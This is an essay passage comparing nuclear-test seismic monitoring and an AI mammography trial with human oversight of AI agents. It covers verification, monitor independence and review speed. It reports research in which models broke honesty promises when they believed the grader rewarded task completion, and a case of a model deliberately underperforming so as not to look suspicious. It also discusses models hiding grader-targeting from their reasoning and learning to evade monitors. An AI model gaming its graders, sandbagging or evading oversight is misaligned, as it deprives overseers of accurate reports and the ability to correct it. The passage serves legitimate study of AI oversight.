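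MASAI reduced the number of human readers from two to one. It didn't test having no human reader, which is the situation for nearly all sessions with AI agents. The nearest equivalent to MASAI's change in Vienna would be to keep the first pass for every event and let software choose which events the lead analyst reviews again. The trial supports that kind of change fairly well, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI monitor can safely send only one session in 20,000 to people. The result also comes from one country and one AI product, so even other screening programmes should be careful about assuming the same gains.

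### Finding out who was right

The MASAI radiologists eventually learned from biopsies and a cancer registry which of their decisions were right. Seismologists have an outside check too, although they usually can't visit the source. They can test a proposed event against the known speeds of seismic waves. Recordings from outside the official network can confirm or refute the event years later, as two temporary sets of instruments in China did for the North Korean event of 2010.

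Some AI work has an equally good check. If an agent reports that it has fixed a program, a reviewer can run the program. Advice on business strategy, or a long research report on a subject the reviewer doesn't know, is much harder to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, so the bias is likely to be strongest where an outside check is missing. Explanations from the AI don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which tested ways of supporting human judges, concludes that it is hard to usefully help people who know that an AI system is usually but not always right.

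A reviewer may also need to know why a system behaved as it did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines models that try to please their grader, the automated process that scores their output during training. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, such a model behaves exactly like one that wants to help the developer, so a reviewer can't tell which kind it is by watching it do its job well. A new model's motives aren't known in advance, so they can't be used to check whether a test of motives works. The researchers therefore had to try their method first on models they had deliberately trained to please one particular authority.

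Seismologists have a similar difficulty because they can establish that the ground shook more easily than they can identify the cause. The 2020 dispute over Lop Nor remains open for this reason. People reviewing AI systems have two advantages over seismologists. The developer can keep a complete record of what an agent did, whereas only one station may detect a small seismic event. The developer can also rerun the same model many times from the same starting point, which is impossible with an earthquake. These advantages help reviewers more in establishing what the agent did than in explaining why, particularly if the model can detect that it is being tested.

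### When the system can react to the reviewer

The IDC can measure its error rates on thousands of earthquakes and expect roughly the same rates next month, because earthquakes don't react to seismometers. A state may try to hide a nuclear test, so the software is probably more likely to miss a secret test than an earthquake of the same size.

AI systems can adapt more directly, because training reinforces whatever behavior scores well. Højmark and colleagues count a monitor of a model in everyday use as a kind of grader, so a model that learns to do what its grader rewards might also learn to do what its overseers want. To measure this, they took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run, neither with safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents described a grader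 that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.

Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
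| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A reviewer who saw only the cases where the grader rewards honesty would think training had made the model more honest, because its rate of broken promises fell from 24% to 9%. The other cases show that its honesty had come to depend much more on whether the grader seemed to reward it. This is a serious problem for oversight because developers normally test models in situations where honesty looks like the rewarded choice.

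The experiment doesn't show that the models people use every day behave like this, because the versions had no safety training and the researchers had planted the beliefs. But the tendency to side with the grader also grew during training on an average of 14 coding tests. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from another company, in which an Anthropic model gained access to the answers for a task and handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

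In that case the model's written reasoning revealed it, but reviewers can't count on this. In tests designed to detect reward-seeking, the o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of their transcripts, but their final actions were aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%. So in some transcripts they aimed their actions at the grader without mentioning it.

Correcting the behaviour may also be harder than correcting an ordinary fault. If a developer punishes a model whenever the monitor catches it, the model may learn to behave well, or it may learn to avoid detection. A state has few chances to learn evasion this way, because it can carry out only a few tests and may never find out what the other side detected, whereas a model can go through a huge number of training attempts and get a score for each.

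Developers have one great advantage over arms inspectors, which is that they can copy a model, change what it believes and compare the two copies, as Højmark and colleagues did. But an error rate measured on one model may not hold for the next, whereas the IDC's error rates for earthquakes mostly change when its own stations, software or staff do.

### Who builds the monitor

A second check is most valuable when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of problems. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of problems will get past both. If the second reviewer misses half of the problems the first one missed, 5% will.

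The nuclear system is fairly independent. Dozens of countries host its stations, and member states can check its work against the raw data. In the Lop Nor dispute, NORSAR could publish a more cautious conclusion than Washington's, and neither the American nor the Chinese government could stop it.

OpenAI, by contrast, makes both the agents and their monitor, sets the severity levels, and chooses which results to publish. If the monitor and the agents come from similar models, they may share blind spots, so that the monitor fails to flag the mistakes the agents are most likely to make. The company also has a commercial interest in finding that its product is safe. Outsiders found gaps in the monitoring in 2026, but they had only three weeks and needed the company's cooperation. Unlike a national data centre, they could not go back to the data whenever they liked.

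This difference comes more from policy than from technology. A developer could give several outside groups lasting access to its records, or have another company's model read some of the sessions, although privacy and trade secrets would limit what it could share. The nuclear system isn't fully independent either, because national centres rely heavily on the same stations as the IDC, and the governments that judge an event often have a political interest in the answer.

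### Days for a bulletin, seconds for a command

Human oversight is usually classified by the person's role, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and one "over the loop" sets the goals and reviews overall performance. The IDC's analysts are in the loop for the official bulletin because they must approve every event before it enters, which works because the bulletin can wait ten days.

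This classification comes from systems that give a person a result to act on, whereas an AI agent acts by itself. An agent that runs one command every five seconds will run 360 in the half hour it takes a serious alert to reach a person at OpenAI, and more than 170,000 in ten days. If a person had to approve each command and took ten seconds to do so, a single agent would need two people reviewing at all times.

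Late review can still be useful. A state considering a nuclear test must consider that it may be caught, and a week's delay in detection hardly weakens that threat. Reviewing an AI agent's work afterwards can also lead to better safeguards or a corrected model. But it may deter a model much less than a state. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change only what a model believes graders reward in particular settings, without changing its underlying preferences.

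A person has to review actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database or sending money abroad, before the agent takes them. If these made up 1% of the agent's commands, the reviewer would get about 170 requests a day, which would take half an hour at ten seconds each. That is feasible for one agent, but not for thousands. The software would also have to recognise which commands can't be undone. And the reviewer would face a long series of almost entirely harmless requests from a system that is almost always right, which is when people are most likely to approve a bad one.
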